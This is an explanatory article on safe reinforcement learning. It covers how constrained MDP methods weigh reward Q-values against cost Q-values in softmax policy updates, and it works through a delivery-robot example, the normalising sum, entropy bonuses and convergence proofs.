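# Softmax policy updates in safe reinforcement learning: weighing reward Q-values against cost Q-values

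## What problem does a safe reinforcement-learning agent solve, and what do its two Q-values measure?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Over many attempts, it learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which records harm, risk or expense, and limits how much cost the agent may accumulate. For example, a delivery robot should arrive quickly without wearing out its motors or frightening pedestrians. These two aims usually conflict, because moving faster tends to cause more wear and frighten more people.

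One family of safe reinforcement-learning methods estimates the future reward and future cost of every action the agent could take. The softmax update combines these two estimates into a score, multiplies the action's current probability by an exponential of that score, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The methods differ mainly in how they weigh the cost estimate against the reward estimate.

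### States, policies and values

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the agent is in some state s, which contains everything about the present that affects what comes next (for a car, perhaps its position and speed). The agent takes an action a, receives a reward r(s,a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), which depends only on the current state and action.

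A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each state, while a randomised policy spreads it over several. A trajectory is a single run through the environment, state after state.

An agent that considered only the next reward would do badly on most tasks, so it should maximise the total reward over the whole trajectory. Trajectories may go on forever, though, and a plain sum could then be infinite. Discounting prevents this by multiplying a reward one step ahead by a discount factor γ, a reward two steps ahead by γ², and so on, where γ is at least 0 and below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of the same reward now. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1−γ). *Convergence and Sample Complexity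 of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes this bound in its definition of the problem. The bound is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 1 for γ = 0, where only the immediate reward counts.

The value of a state is the discounted total that the agent can expect from it:

V_r(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting at s₀ = s and following π.

E is the average over all trajectories that the policy and environment might produce. Averaging V_r(s) over the possible starting states gives a single number, V_r, that measures the policy's overall performance on reward.

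The Q-value asks a slightly different question. Q_r(s,a) is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s now, whatever its policy would have chosen, and follows the policy from then on. The two quantities fit together simply, since the value of a state is the average of its Q-values under the policy:

V_r(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q_r(s,a).

The advantage, A_r(s,a) = Q_r(s,a) − V_r(s), measures how much better action a is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Advantages can be positive or negative, and they average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities. All of these values describe the current policy, not the best possible one, so they change when the policy changes.

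### Adding a cost and a limit

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost c(s,a) for each state and action. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* and call it the prevalent formalism in the field. Replacing r by c in the definitions above gives V_c, Q_c(s,a) and A_c(s,a): the expected discounted cost of the policy, of a single action, and of that action relative to the policy's habits. The problem is then

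maximise V_r over all policies, subject to V_c ≤ b,

where b is the cost limit. A policy that meets the limit is feasible, and the theory assumes that at least one exists.

The limit applies to a discounted total, so its size is a little hard to interpret. An agent that incurs a constant cost of x per step has V_c = x/(1−γ), so with γ = 0.99, a limit of 10 amounts to about 0.1 per step. Ding and colleagues set a lower limit on a "utility", while others set an upper limit on a cost. Reversing the sign of both sides of the constraint converts one form into the other. Many papers allow several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough to show how the methods work.

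A linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints) solves the CMDP exactly if the environment is small and all its transition probabilities are known. Learning methods are for the more common case where the agent does not know those probabilities or there are too many states to list.

### Why reward and cost keep separate Q-values

A designer could subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward before training, then train an ordinary agent on the difference, with one Q-value per action and no constraint. This sometimes works, but the right multiple is hard to choose. The designer knows the limit in units of cost, but the multiple that makes the best policy respect that limit depends on the transition probabilities, as Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, and the agent does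 not know these. The designer also can't use a merged Q-value to check the constraint, because a value of 0.2 might mean a high reward with a high cost or a modest reward with no cost.

Keeping the two apart gives nothing up, because an algorithm can merge them whenever it likes. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that when reward and cost share the same discount factor, the value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the values. The same holds for Q-values, so an action's score under an exchange rate λ is

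Q_r(s,a) − λ Q_c(s,a).

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on each unit of cost. If the algorithm changes λ, it can recompute every score for the current policy by subtracting λ times the cost Q-value from the reward Q-value, without gathering new experience. The identity fails if reward and cost have different discount factors.

For some tasks, no fixed exchange rate is good enough. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example in which an agent monitors two regions from a base. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing each move by a fair coin toss solves the task exactly, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each of the three places.

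If the designer adds the three rewards together with fixed weights, the result is an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. A deterministic policy always leaves the base in the same direction, so in the long run at least one region gets no visits. The coin-tossing policy can at best tie with this optimal policy on the weighted sum, so maximizing the sum does not single out the policy that meets the requirements.

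### How the agent learns the two Q-values

The definitions of Q_r and Q_c involve an average over endless futures, which the agent cannot compute directly. Temporal-difference learning estimates them from experience, one step at a time. The agent keeps a table with a current guess for each state and action. It takes action a in state s, observes the reward r and the next state s′, and draws its next action a′ from its policy. Then it corrects the guess:

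Q_r(s,a) ← Q_r(s,a) + β [ r + γ Q_r(s′,a′) − Q_r(s,a) ].

The learning rate β is a small positive number. The first two terms in the bracket, the reward just received and the discounted estimate of all later rewards, add up to a new estimate of the discounted total. The whole bracket is this new estimate minus the old one, and the update moves the table entry a fraction β of the way from the old estimate to the new one.

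The same step of experience also updates the cost table, using the same rule with c in place of r. This calculation uses neither the reward nor the limit. Suppose the guess for Q_c(s,a) is 2, the step incurs a cost of 1, the guess for the next state and action is 3, and γ = 0.9. The fresh estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so the surprise is 1.7. With β = 0.1, the guess rises to 2.17.

*CRPO* (Xu, Lang and Lan, 2021) uses exactly this scheme, with one table for reward and one for each cost. It cites earlier proofs that the tables converge to the true Q-values if the policy stays fixed during learning. The cost table shows which actions have high costs. Averaging its entries over the starting states and the policy's action probabilities also gives an estimate of V_c, which the algorithm can compare with b without further interaction with the environment. If the cost Q-values are wrong, this check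 may pass a policy that exceeds the limit.

### A two-action example

The smallest useful CMDP has one state, two actions and γ = 0, so each Q-value is just the immediate reward or cost. For example, a delivery robot can go fast, with reward 1 and cost 1, or slow, with reward 0.4 and cost 0. The cost limit is b = 0.4.

Let p be the probability that the robot goes fast. Then

V_r = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.4 = 0.4 + 0.6p, and V_c = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

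Reward rises with p, so the robot should go fast as often as the limit permits, with p = 0.4. Its reward is then 0.4 + 0.24 = 0.64.

| Policy | Reward V_r | Cost V_c | Within the limit of 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0.40 | 0 | Yes |
| Fast with probability 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.4 | Yes, exactly |
| Fast with probability 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.5 | No |
| Always fast | 1.00 | 1 | No |

The optimal policy is randomised, and neither deterministic policy comes close to it. "Always fast" breaks the limit, while "always slow" leaves the whole allowance unused and earns 0.24 less reward than the optimum.

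This means the agent cannot simply pick the action with the highest score, which is the usual way to turn Q-values into behaviour. Under an exchange rate λ, "fast" scores 1 − λ and "slow" scores 0.4. If λ is below 0.6 the robot always goes fast, and if λ is above 0.6 it always goes slow. At exactly 0.6 the scores tie, so every value of p, including p = 1, is equally good and nothing in the rule selects 0.4. The 2020 blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the general point that even with the optimal multiplier, maximising the merged reward may return a deterministic policy that fails the original problem. The agent needs a procedure that adjusts probabilities gradually and can settle at an intermediate value.

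Larger problems require very little randomness. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy. With a single constraint, the agent needs to mix two actions in at most one state and can act deterministically everywhere else. The effect looks so large in the robot example because that problem has only one state. Geibel (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints*, compared methods on randomly generated problems with 2 to 50 states. The exact linear-programming solutions seldom randomised, and a simpler method that looked only for deterministic policies, by trying different fixed weights, did about as well. Geibel adds that one can construct problems by hand where the simpler method does worse, and the two-action example is one of these.

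Some designers prefer to avoid randomised policies. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions accountability and explainability as reasons, because it is awkward to defend a car whose behaviour depends on chance. But using only deterministic policies can lower the achievable reward, and it makes the mathematics harder. With two constraints, even deciding whether any deterministic policy satisfies both is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known.

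The limit also means that the best behaviour in one state of a CMDP can depend on how often the agent starts in another, because V_c is an average over all starting states. In an ordinary MDP, one policy is best from every starting state. The same blog post gives an example with a left state, where moving right is rewarding but counts against the constraint, and a right state that counts towards meeting it. An agent that always starts on the left must never move right. If it starts there only three-quarters of the time, it may move right with probability one third, because its starts in the right state offset those moves.

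### What a limit on the average allows

V_c is an expected cost, so limiting it does not directly limit the cost of any single run. The robot that goes fast with probability 0.4 has an expected cost of 0.4, which is exactly its limit. On average, six trips in ten have a cost of 0, and the other four each have a cost of 1, which is two and a half times the limit.

Longer tasks have the same feature. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. If the limit on expected damage is 5, an optimal policy without memory goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. The average damage is then 5, but about one episode in six has none and about one in three has more than 5. A policy that counted its own damage could go left five times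 and then right, which would earn the same average reward and keep damage from ever exceeding 5. Both policies have the same expected reward and damage, so they are equally good solutions to the CMDP.

A limit on expected, or average, cost suits fuel, wear or delay across a large fleet, because the operator's total losses depend on the average. It is a poor fit when one bad run is a disaster. Geibel gives the example of a battery-powered robot that collects items, and observes that nobody wants it to stay charged only on average. The alternative in such cases is to cap the probability that a single run exceeds the limit. Wachi and colleagues list seven forms of constraint, some of which must hold at every step. They attribute the popularity of limits on expected cost partly to the mathematics, since cost then has the same structure as reward and the two values can be added, subtracted and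 learned in the same way.

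## Where does the softmax update come from, and what does its normalising sum do?

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action can never reach the delivery robot's best policy, which is to go fast 40% of the time. The softmax update avoids this problem by shifting the action probabilities gradually. It comes from a compromise, in each state, between raising the average score and staying close to the current policy.

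### Deriving the update

Let Q(s,a) stand for whatever score the algorithm uses. It could be the reward Q-value, minus the cost Q-value, or a combination such as Q_r − λQ_c. If π_t is the current policy, the new policy in state s is the distribution π that maximises

Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a) − (1/α) KL(π ‖ π_t).

The first term is the average score of an action drawn from π. The second contains the KL divergence, a measure of how far π is from π_t:

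KL(π ‖ π_t) = Σ_a π(a|s) log [ π(a|s) / π_t(a|s) ],

where log is the natural logarithm. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The step size α controls how much a move costs. With a small α, even a slight change of policy is expensive, while with a very large α the penalty almost vanishes and the best choice is close to "always take the top action".

The solution is

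π_{t+1}(a|s) = π_t(a|s) exp(αQ(s,a)) / Z_t(s), with Z_t(s) = Σ_a π_t(a|s) exp(αQ(s,a)).

A short substitution proves it. Taking logarithms of this formula and solving for the score gives Q(s,a) = (1/α) [log π_{t+1}(a|s) − log π_t(a|s) + log Z_t(s)]. If we put this into the objective, the terms in π_t cancel and what remains is

(1/α) log Z_t(s) − (1/α) KL(π ‖ π_{t+1}).

Only the second part depends on π. Its maximum is zero, which it reaches only when π equals π_{t+1}. The softmax update is therefore the unique maximiser of the objective, and the maximum value is (1/α) log Z_t(s).

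This procedure is an instance of mirror descent, a general optimisation method that maximises a linear gain minus a distance from the current point. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) compares KL with half the squared Euclidean distance, which gives an update that adds αQ to each probability, then projects the result back onto the set of valid distributions. After one such step, a robot that starts at 50/50 and scores actions by reward would go fast with probability 0.8 if α = 1, and with probability 1 if α = 2. The softmax update gives about 0.65 and 0.77. It never reduces a positive probability to zero or raises a probability that is already zero, so methods that use it start from a policy that gives every action some chance. The same paper proves equally fast convergence for both distances.

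### Why each state can have its own update

The update can improve each state separately because the Q-value already includes the later consequences of each action. However, Q-values are calculated on the assumption that the agent follows the old policy afterwards. That assumption becomes less accurate as the policy changes, which is a good reason to penalise large changes.

Let V be the overall value, and let d(s) be the share of discounted time that the current policy spends in state s. The derivative of V with respect to π(a|s) is d(s)Q(s,a)/(1−γ), so states that the agent visits often count for more. If the distance penalty also weights each state's KL divergence by d(s), this factor cancels between the gain and the penalty, and the agent can solve the problem one state at a time without knowing d(s). *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) obtains the same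 state-by-state split for agents that maximise long-run average reward, provided that the starting distribution covers every state, because a state with weight zero would drop out of the problem.

The weights d(s) come from the current policy and change with it. *On the Linear convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Algorithm* (2021) points out that nobody knew whether the weighted penalty is a Bregman divergence, the type of distance that standard mirror descent theory assumes, so it describes the method as a variant of mirror descent. This affects which theorems one can use, but not the formula.

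### One step for the delivery robot

Suppose the robot starts at 50/50 and takes one step with α = 1. If it scores by reward alone, the multipliers are exp(1) ≈ 2.718 for fast and exp(0.4) ≈ 1.492 for slow. Then

Z = 0.5 × 2.718 + 0.5 × 1.492 ≈ 2.105,

and the new probability of going fast is 0.5 × 2.718 / 2.105 ≈ 0.646. The other rows of the table use the same calculation with different scores.

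| Score | Fast | Slow | Z | New P(fast), equal to V_c | New V_r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.4 | 2.105 | 0.646 | 0.787 |
| Minus cost | −1 | 0 | 0.684 | 0.269 | 0.561 |
| Half reward minus half cost | 0 | 0.2 | 1.111 | 0.450 | 0.670 |

A step on cost alone lowers the robot's cost more than the limit of 0.4 requires, giving up reward it could have earned within the limit. The equal blend also lowers the cost, but leaves it above the limit.

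With two actions there is an easier way to do the sum. The odds of going fast are P(fast)/P(slow), and since both probabilities have the same Z underneath, it disappears from the ratio. Taking logarithms gives

new log-odds = old log-odds + α [Q(fast) − Q(slow)].

The whole update is therefore one addition to the log-odds. At 50/50 the log-odds are 0. The reward step adds 0.6, the cost step adds −1, and the blended step adds −0.2. A reward step followed by a cost step takes the log-odds to −0.4, a probability of 0.401, and a single step on Q_r − Q_c has the same result. This is close to the optimum only by coincidence, since repeating the pair of steps would take the probability to 0.31. The order of the steps doesn't matter here because γ = 0 and the Q-values stay fixed. In longer tasks the Q-values change with the policy, so the order can matter.

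When the exchange rate λ is 0.6, the two scores tie, so the update adds zero and doesn't change the robot's policy, even if its cost is above the limit.

With more than two actions, the update adds to the log-ratio of any pair in the same way. How much an addition changes a probability depends on where that probability starts. With two actions, adding 0.6 to the log-ratio raises the robot's probability of choosing one of them from 50% to 65%, but from 1% to only 1.8%.

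### The same rule from policy gradients

A second route to the formula starts from gradient ascent. Suppose the agent stores one number θ(s,a) for each state and action and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(a|s) = exp(θ(s,a)) / Σ_a′ exp(θ(s,a′)).

An ordinary policy gradient method changes each softmax parameter in proportion to its effect on V, which is d(s) π(a|s) A(s,a)/(1−γ), where A is the advantage. The factor π(a|s) slows learning for actions the agent rarely takes. If the robot scores actions by reward and goes fast only 1% of the time, a gradient step of size 1 raises the log-odds of going fast by about 0.012.

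The natural policy gradient (NPG), which Kakade introduced in 2001, corrects for this. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly small changes in θ affect the action probabilities. With a table of θ values, each state has its own block of F, and multiplying that block by the advantages gives

d(s) π(a|s) [ A(s,a) − Σ_a′ π(a′|s) A(s,a′) ] = d(s) π(a|s) A(s,a),

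because advantages average to zero under the policy. This is the ordinary gradient, apart from the factor 1/(1−γ). Undoing F therefore leaves A(s,a)/(1−γ), and a step of size η is

θ(s,a) ← θ(s,a) + η A(s,a)/(1−γ).

Adding to θ multiplies the probability by an exponential, which gives the softmax update with α = η/(1−γ). The robot's log-odds now rise by 0.6 times α from any starting point. F has no ordinary inverse, because adding the same number to every θ in a state leaves the policy unchanged. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, use a generalised inverse and show that the ambiguity is only a constant in each state, which normalisation removes.

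The same step size can produce updates of very different strength in different papers, because not every update includes the factor 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, η = 0.01 already means α = 1. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* builds the factor into its distance penalty, so its η is this section's α. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, also have no such factor, because they do not discount.

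*Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Cen and colleagues, 2021) credits Neu, Jonsson and Gómez (2017) with first interpreting the natural policy gradient (NPG) as mirror descent. NPG's exact match with the softmax update depends on the policy having a separate parameter for every state and action.

### A running total of past scores

Researchers in online learning knew the same rule as "multiplicative weights". A learner repeatedly chooses among several options, sees each one's payoff, and multiplies each option's weight by an exponential of its payoff. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) mentions that some authors multiply by 1 + αQ instead. The two versions nearly agree for small steps (1.105 against 1.1 when αQ = 0.1) but differ substantially for large ones (2.718 against 2 when αQ = 1).

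This view makes it clear how much of the past a policy carries with it. As Lee and Ryu write it, repeated updates give

π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_0(a|s) exp( α_0Q_0(s,a) + α_1Q_1(s,a) + … + α_tQ_t(s,a) ),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and Q_i is the score under the policy of round i. The policy is the starting policy times an exponential of everything added since. In safe reinforcement learning, this means that a change of scoring rule does not wipe out earlier steps. If the robot takes ten steps on reward with α = 1, its log-odds reach 6 and it goes fast 99.8% of the time. It then needs six steps on cost just to get back to 50/50.

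### What the normalising sum does

The most basic purpose of Z_t(s) is to make the new probabilities add up to one, so it must include the old probabilities as well as the exponentials. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* omits the old probabilities from its printed formula for the sum, which must be a slip. With that formula, the denominator in the robot's reward step would be 4.210 instead of 2.105, and the new probabilities would add up to one half.

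Z also cancels any constant added to all the scores in a state. If every Q-value rises by k, each exponential and Z both grow by a factor of exp(αk), so their ratio stays the same. The constant can differ from state to state. Q-values and advantages differ only by V(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so some papers write the update with Q-values and others, such as *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026), with advantages.

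The same cancellation removes the cost limit b from the policy update. The Lagrangian of a constrained problem, V_r − λ(V_c − b), includes b, but b adds the same amount to every action's score and so doesn't change the probabilities. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) describes a basic scheme in which the exponent contains only the weighted sum of reward and constraint Q-values, and the limit affects the policy only through the weight λ.

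Normalisation does not cancel a change of scale, so doubling every score has the same effect as doubling α. If a designer measures cost in cents instead of euros, the cost Q-values grow a hundredfold, and λ must shrink by the same factor to keep the update the same.

### The normalising sum as a soft maximum

The quantity (1/α) log Z_t(s) always lies between the policy's average score in the state and the highest score of any action. It is close to the average when the step size α is small and approaches the maximum as α grows. For the robot scoring by reward, the average is 0.7 and the maximum is 1, and (1/α) log Z is 0.704 with α = 0.1, 0.744 with α = 1 and 0.931 with α = 10.

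The lower bound, log Z_t(s) ≥ α Σ_a π_t(a|s) Q(s,a), follows from Jensen's inequality, which says that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. One can also say exactly how large the gap is. Averaging the logarithm of the update formula over the old policy gives

log Z_t(s) = α Σ_a π_t(a|s) Q(s,a) + KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1}).

For the robot's reward step with α = 1, this is 0.744, which is the average of 0.7 plus an excess of 0.044. The excess measures how far the step moved the policy, and it is zero only if all the actions the policy might choose have the same score. Proofs that repeated updates improve the policy use this fact.

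An action's probability rises only if exp(αQ(s,a)) exceeds Z, which means its score must exceed the soft maximum, (1/α) log Z. An action can therefore score slightly above average and still lose probability. Suppose the robot also has a medium speed with reward 0.72 and starts with probability one third on each of its three speeds. Medium's reward is above the average of 0.707 but below the soft maximum, which is 0.736 with α = 1. Its probability falls from 33.3% to 32.8% because fast gains so much more.

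### Adding an entropy bonus

If the score is fixed, repeated softmax updates keep shifting probability towards the best action. Many algorithms counter this with an entropy bonus, maximising the score plus τ times the policy's entropy, where τ sets the strength of the bonus. The entropy in a state, −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), is zero when the policy is deterministic and largest when all actions are equally likely.

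In effect, each action's score rises by −τ log π_t(a|s), which is large for rare actions. Putting this into the exponent gives

π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_t(a|s)^(1−ατ) exp(αQ(s,a)).

The only visible change is that the old probability is now raised to a power below one. Q must also include the entropy bonuses the agent will collect in later states. Cen and colleagues analyse this rule for ατ up to 1. At ατ = 1, the power is zero and the old policy drops out of the formula. This case is known as soft policy iteration.

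In the two-action example, the robot now multiplies its old log-odds by 1 − ατ before adding the new score difference, so old scores gradually lose influence. With reward as the score, α = 1 and τ = 0.5, the log-odds go from 0 to 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, and approach 1.2, where the robot goes fast 77% of the time. Without the bonus, they would keep growing by 0.6 at every step.

In constrained problems, the entropy bonus also ensures that each exchange rate λ leads to exactly one mixed policy, in which the log-odds of going fast settle at (0.6 − λ)/τ. For τ = 0.5, a λ of about 0.80 gives the policy that goes fast 40% of the time, which no λ could single out without the bonus. Gladin, Rudenko and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence*, rely on this uniqueness. For each fixed λ, they combine reward and cost into one score and run ordinary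 entropy-regularised NPG on it.

With the bonus, the agent no longer maximises reward alone, so its policy can fall short of the best unconstrained reward. Cen and colleagues show that this shortfall is at most τ log|A|/(1−γ), where |A| is the number of actions. For the robot with no cost limit and τ = 0.5, the bound is 0.35 and the actual shortfall is 0.14. A smaller τ reduces the shortfall, but the influence of earlier policies then fades more slowly at a given step size.

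A close relative of the entropy bonus penalises distance from a fixed reference policy μ instead. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) derives the corresponding rule, which in the notation used here is

π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s)^(ατ) π_t(a|s)^(1−ατ) exp(αQ(s,a)).

The update now blends the reference μ with the old policy before applying the scores. If μ gives every action the same probability, its factor is a constant that normalisation cancels, so the rule reduces to the one with the entropy bonus.

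### When the sum is hard to compute

For a robot with two speeds, Z has two terms. A sum over a hundred actions would still be easy to compute, but the number of terms grows quickly when an action has several parts. A robot arm with seven joints and ten settings for each has ten million possible actions, and the agent would have to recompute the sum in every state after every update.

If the actions are continuous, such as a steering angle or a motor torque, the sum becomes an integral:

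Z_t(s) = ∫ π_t(a|s) exp(αQ(s,a)) da.

When a neural network supplies the Q-values, this integral generally has no closed form. The agent could estimate it by sampling actions from the current policy and averaging exp(αQ(s,a)), but a few rare actions may account for most of the total. Suppose α = 10, and one action in a thousand has a Q-value of 1 while the rest have a Q-value of 0. The true Z is about 23, and the rare action contributes 22 of that. A sample of 100 actions has a 90% chance of missing the rare action and giving an estimate of 1.

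Even with an exact Z, the agent must still store the new policy. For continuous actions, the policy is often a bell curve whose centre and width come from a network, and multiplying a bell curve by exp(αQ) usually gives some other shape. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* describes the standard remedy, which is to pick the policy in the available family with the smallest KL divergence from the exact update. Log Z is the same for every candidate policy in that comparison, so deep-learning methods can leave it out.

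## Why does repeating the update lead to a near-optimal policy?

A short proof shows that repeated softmax updates end near the best policy and do not stop at one that is only locally best. This is not obvious, because each update uses Q-values that assume the agent will keep its old policy afterwards. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) also gives a small MDP in which the value V is not a concave function of the policy, so a method that improves the policy step by step could in principle stop at a local optimum. The proof is easiest to follow for an agent that only maximises reward, with rewards between 0 and 1 and exact Q-values, and methods with a cost limit reuse most of it.

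### From a gap in value to gaps in single states

Let π* be the optimal policy and Q_t the Q-values of the current policy π_t. The performance difference lemma, which Agarwal and colleagues credit to Kakade and Langford (2002), turns the gap between the two policies into a sum over states:

V(π*) − V(π_t) = 1/(1−γ) × Σ_s d*(s) Σ_a [π*(a|s) − π_t(a|s)] Q_t(s,a).

Here d*(s) is the share of discounted time that the optimal policy π* spends in state s. The inner sum is the advantage of taking one action from π* in state s and then following π_t.

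We can see why the lemma holds by considering an agent that follows π* for k steps and π_t from then on. Its value is V(π_t) when k = 0 and approaches V(π*) as k grows. When k increases by one, the agent uses π* for one more action, which changes the value by γ^k times the inner sum, averaged over the states the agent may have reached after k steps. Adding up these changes for every k gives the formula.

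If the delivery robot has no cost limit, its optimal policy is to always go fast. Starting from 50/50, the inner sum is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, which equals the gap between the optimal policy's reward of 1 and the 50/50 policy's reward of 0.7.

The lemma addresses the concern about local optima. If π_t is worse than π*, the right-hand side is positive, so in at least one state that π* visits, some action has a higher Q-value than π_t's average there. The weights d*(s) also stay fixed as π_t changes, which the next step relies on.

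### Adding up the rounds

Taking logarithms of the update gives log [π_{t+1}(a|s)/π_t(a|s)] = αQ_t(s,a) − log Z_t(s). Averaging both sides over the actions of the optimal policy gives

KL(π*‖π_t) − KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) = α Σ_a π*(a|s) Q_t(s,a) − log Z_t(s).

The left side is how much one update reduces the distance to the optimal policy in state s. The right side contains the optimal policy's average score, which the lemma compares with the current policy's average score. The proof therefore requires an upper bound on log Z in terms of the current policy's average score.

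Consider log Z_t(s) as a function of α. It starts at zero, its initial slope is the current policy's average score, and its second derivative is the variance of the scores under a reweighted version of the policy. The scores lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so the variance is at most 1/(1−γ)², and therefore

log Z_t(s) ≤ α Σ_a π_t(a|s) Q_t(s,a) + α²/(2(1−γ)²).

This bound is loose. In the robot's reward step with α = 1, log Z exceeds the average by 0.044, while the last term is 0.5.

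Putting the bound into the KL identity and dividing by α gives, for every state and every round,

Σ_a [π*(a|s) − π_t(a|s)] Q_t(s,a) ≤ (1/α) [KL(π*‖π_t) − KL(π*‖π_{t+1})] + α/(2(1−γ)²).

Now add this up over T rounds. The distance KL(π*‖π_1) appears with a minus sign in the first round and a plus sign in the second, so it cancels, and so does every later distance except the last. The last is never negative, so dropping it is safe. The first is at most log|A| if the agent starts by choosing uniformly among its |A| actions. Weighting the states by d* and applying the lemma gives

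average gap ≤ 1/(1−γ) × [ log|A|/(αT) + α/(2(1−γ)²) ].

A small step size makes the first term large because the agent moves slowly, and a large one makes the second term large. The best compromise is α = (1−γ)√(2 log|A|/T), which leads to

average gap ≤ √(2 log|A|/T) / (1−γ)².

With two actions and 1,000 rounds, the guaranteed gap is about 0.037 for γ = 0, where values lie between 0 and 1. For γ = 0.9, values lie between 0 and 10 and the gap is 3.7, so the guarantee is weak. Using a sharper bound on the variance (at most a quarter of the squared range) and doubling the step size halves both gaps. Halving them again takes four times as many rounds.

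The robot does better than its guarantee. With the tuned step size of 0.037, its average gap over 1,000 rounds is about 0.019. Nearly all of that comes from the early rounds, and by the end the gap is about one ten-billionth. Because the average includes those early rounds, it can stay high long after the current policy has become excellent.

The number of states does not appear in the bound, and the number of actions appears only inside a logarithm. Ordinary gradient ascent on the same softmax parameters also reaches the optimum eventually, but Zhan and colleagues cite a lower bound by Li and colleagues showing that it can take time exponential in the number of states. The starting policy also affects the bound. If it gives the best action a probability of only 1%, the initial distance can be log 100 ≈ 4.6 instead of log 2 ≈ 0.7.

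### Why a fixed objective allows faster rates

The bound above adds the same penalty in every round for e_t(s), the amount by which log Z exceeds α times the average score. If the Q-values are exact and the objective stays the same, a large e_t(s) also means that the policy has improved a lot, so e_t(s) cannot stay large for long.

The proof applies the performance difference lemma to two successive policies and replaces the Q-values by logarithms, as before:

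V(π_{t+1}) − V(π_t) = 1/(α(1−γ)) × Σ_s d_{t+1}(s) [ KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t) + e_t(s) ].

Neither term in the bracket can be negative, so no update lowers the value, whatever the starting state. The agent spends at least a share 1−γ of its discounted time in its starting state, so if we draw the starting states from d*, the average excess in a round is at most α times that round's improvement in value. Values never exceed 1/(1−γ), so the improvements add up to at most 1/(1−γ), however many rounds there are.

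Using this in place of the fixed penalty gives the result of Agarwal and colleagues:

V(π*) − V(π_T) ≤ 1/((1−γ)T) × [ log|A|/α + 1/(1−γ) ].

This holds for the last policy because the policies never get worse, so the last one is at least as good as the average. If α is at least (1−γ) log|A|, the gap is at most 2/((1−γ)²T). After 1,000 rounds, this bound is 0.002 for γ = 0 and 0.2 for γ = 0.9, compared with 0.037 and 3.7 for the square-root bound with two actions. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 with two actions and γ = 0.9 takes 2,000 rounds under this bound and about 1.4 million under the square-root bound.

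A fixed step size cannot guarantee much more than this because actions can be nearly tied. Suppose there is one state, γ = 0, and two actions whose rewards differ by δ. If the policy starts at 50/50, its gap from the optimal reward after T rounds is δ/(1 + exp(αδT)). This gap shrinks exponentially for any given δ, but at the worst δ, about 1.28/(αT), it is still about 0.28/(αT). Growing step sizes can overcome this. Zhan and colleagues list three ways to get a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor each round: adapting the step size, choosing it by an exact line search, or increasing it geometrically.

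An entropy bonus gives a linear rate with a fixed step size. In the robot example with α = 1 and τ = 0.5, each update halved the distance between the log-odds and their end point. When γ is above zero, the Q-values have to settle as well, which slows things down. In the notation used here, the bound of Zhan and colleagues for reaching an error ε is about

1/(ατ(1−γ)) × log(1/ε) rounds.

With γ = 0.9 and the same α and τ, reducing the error to a hundredth of its size takes about 92 rounds. Cen and colleagues prove that convergence becomes quadratic close to the optimum, where each new error is roughly proportional to the square of the last. In both cases, the policy converges to the optimum with the bonus included.

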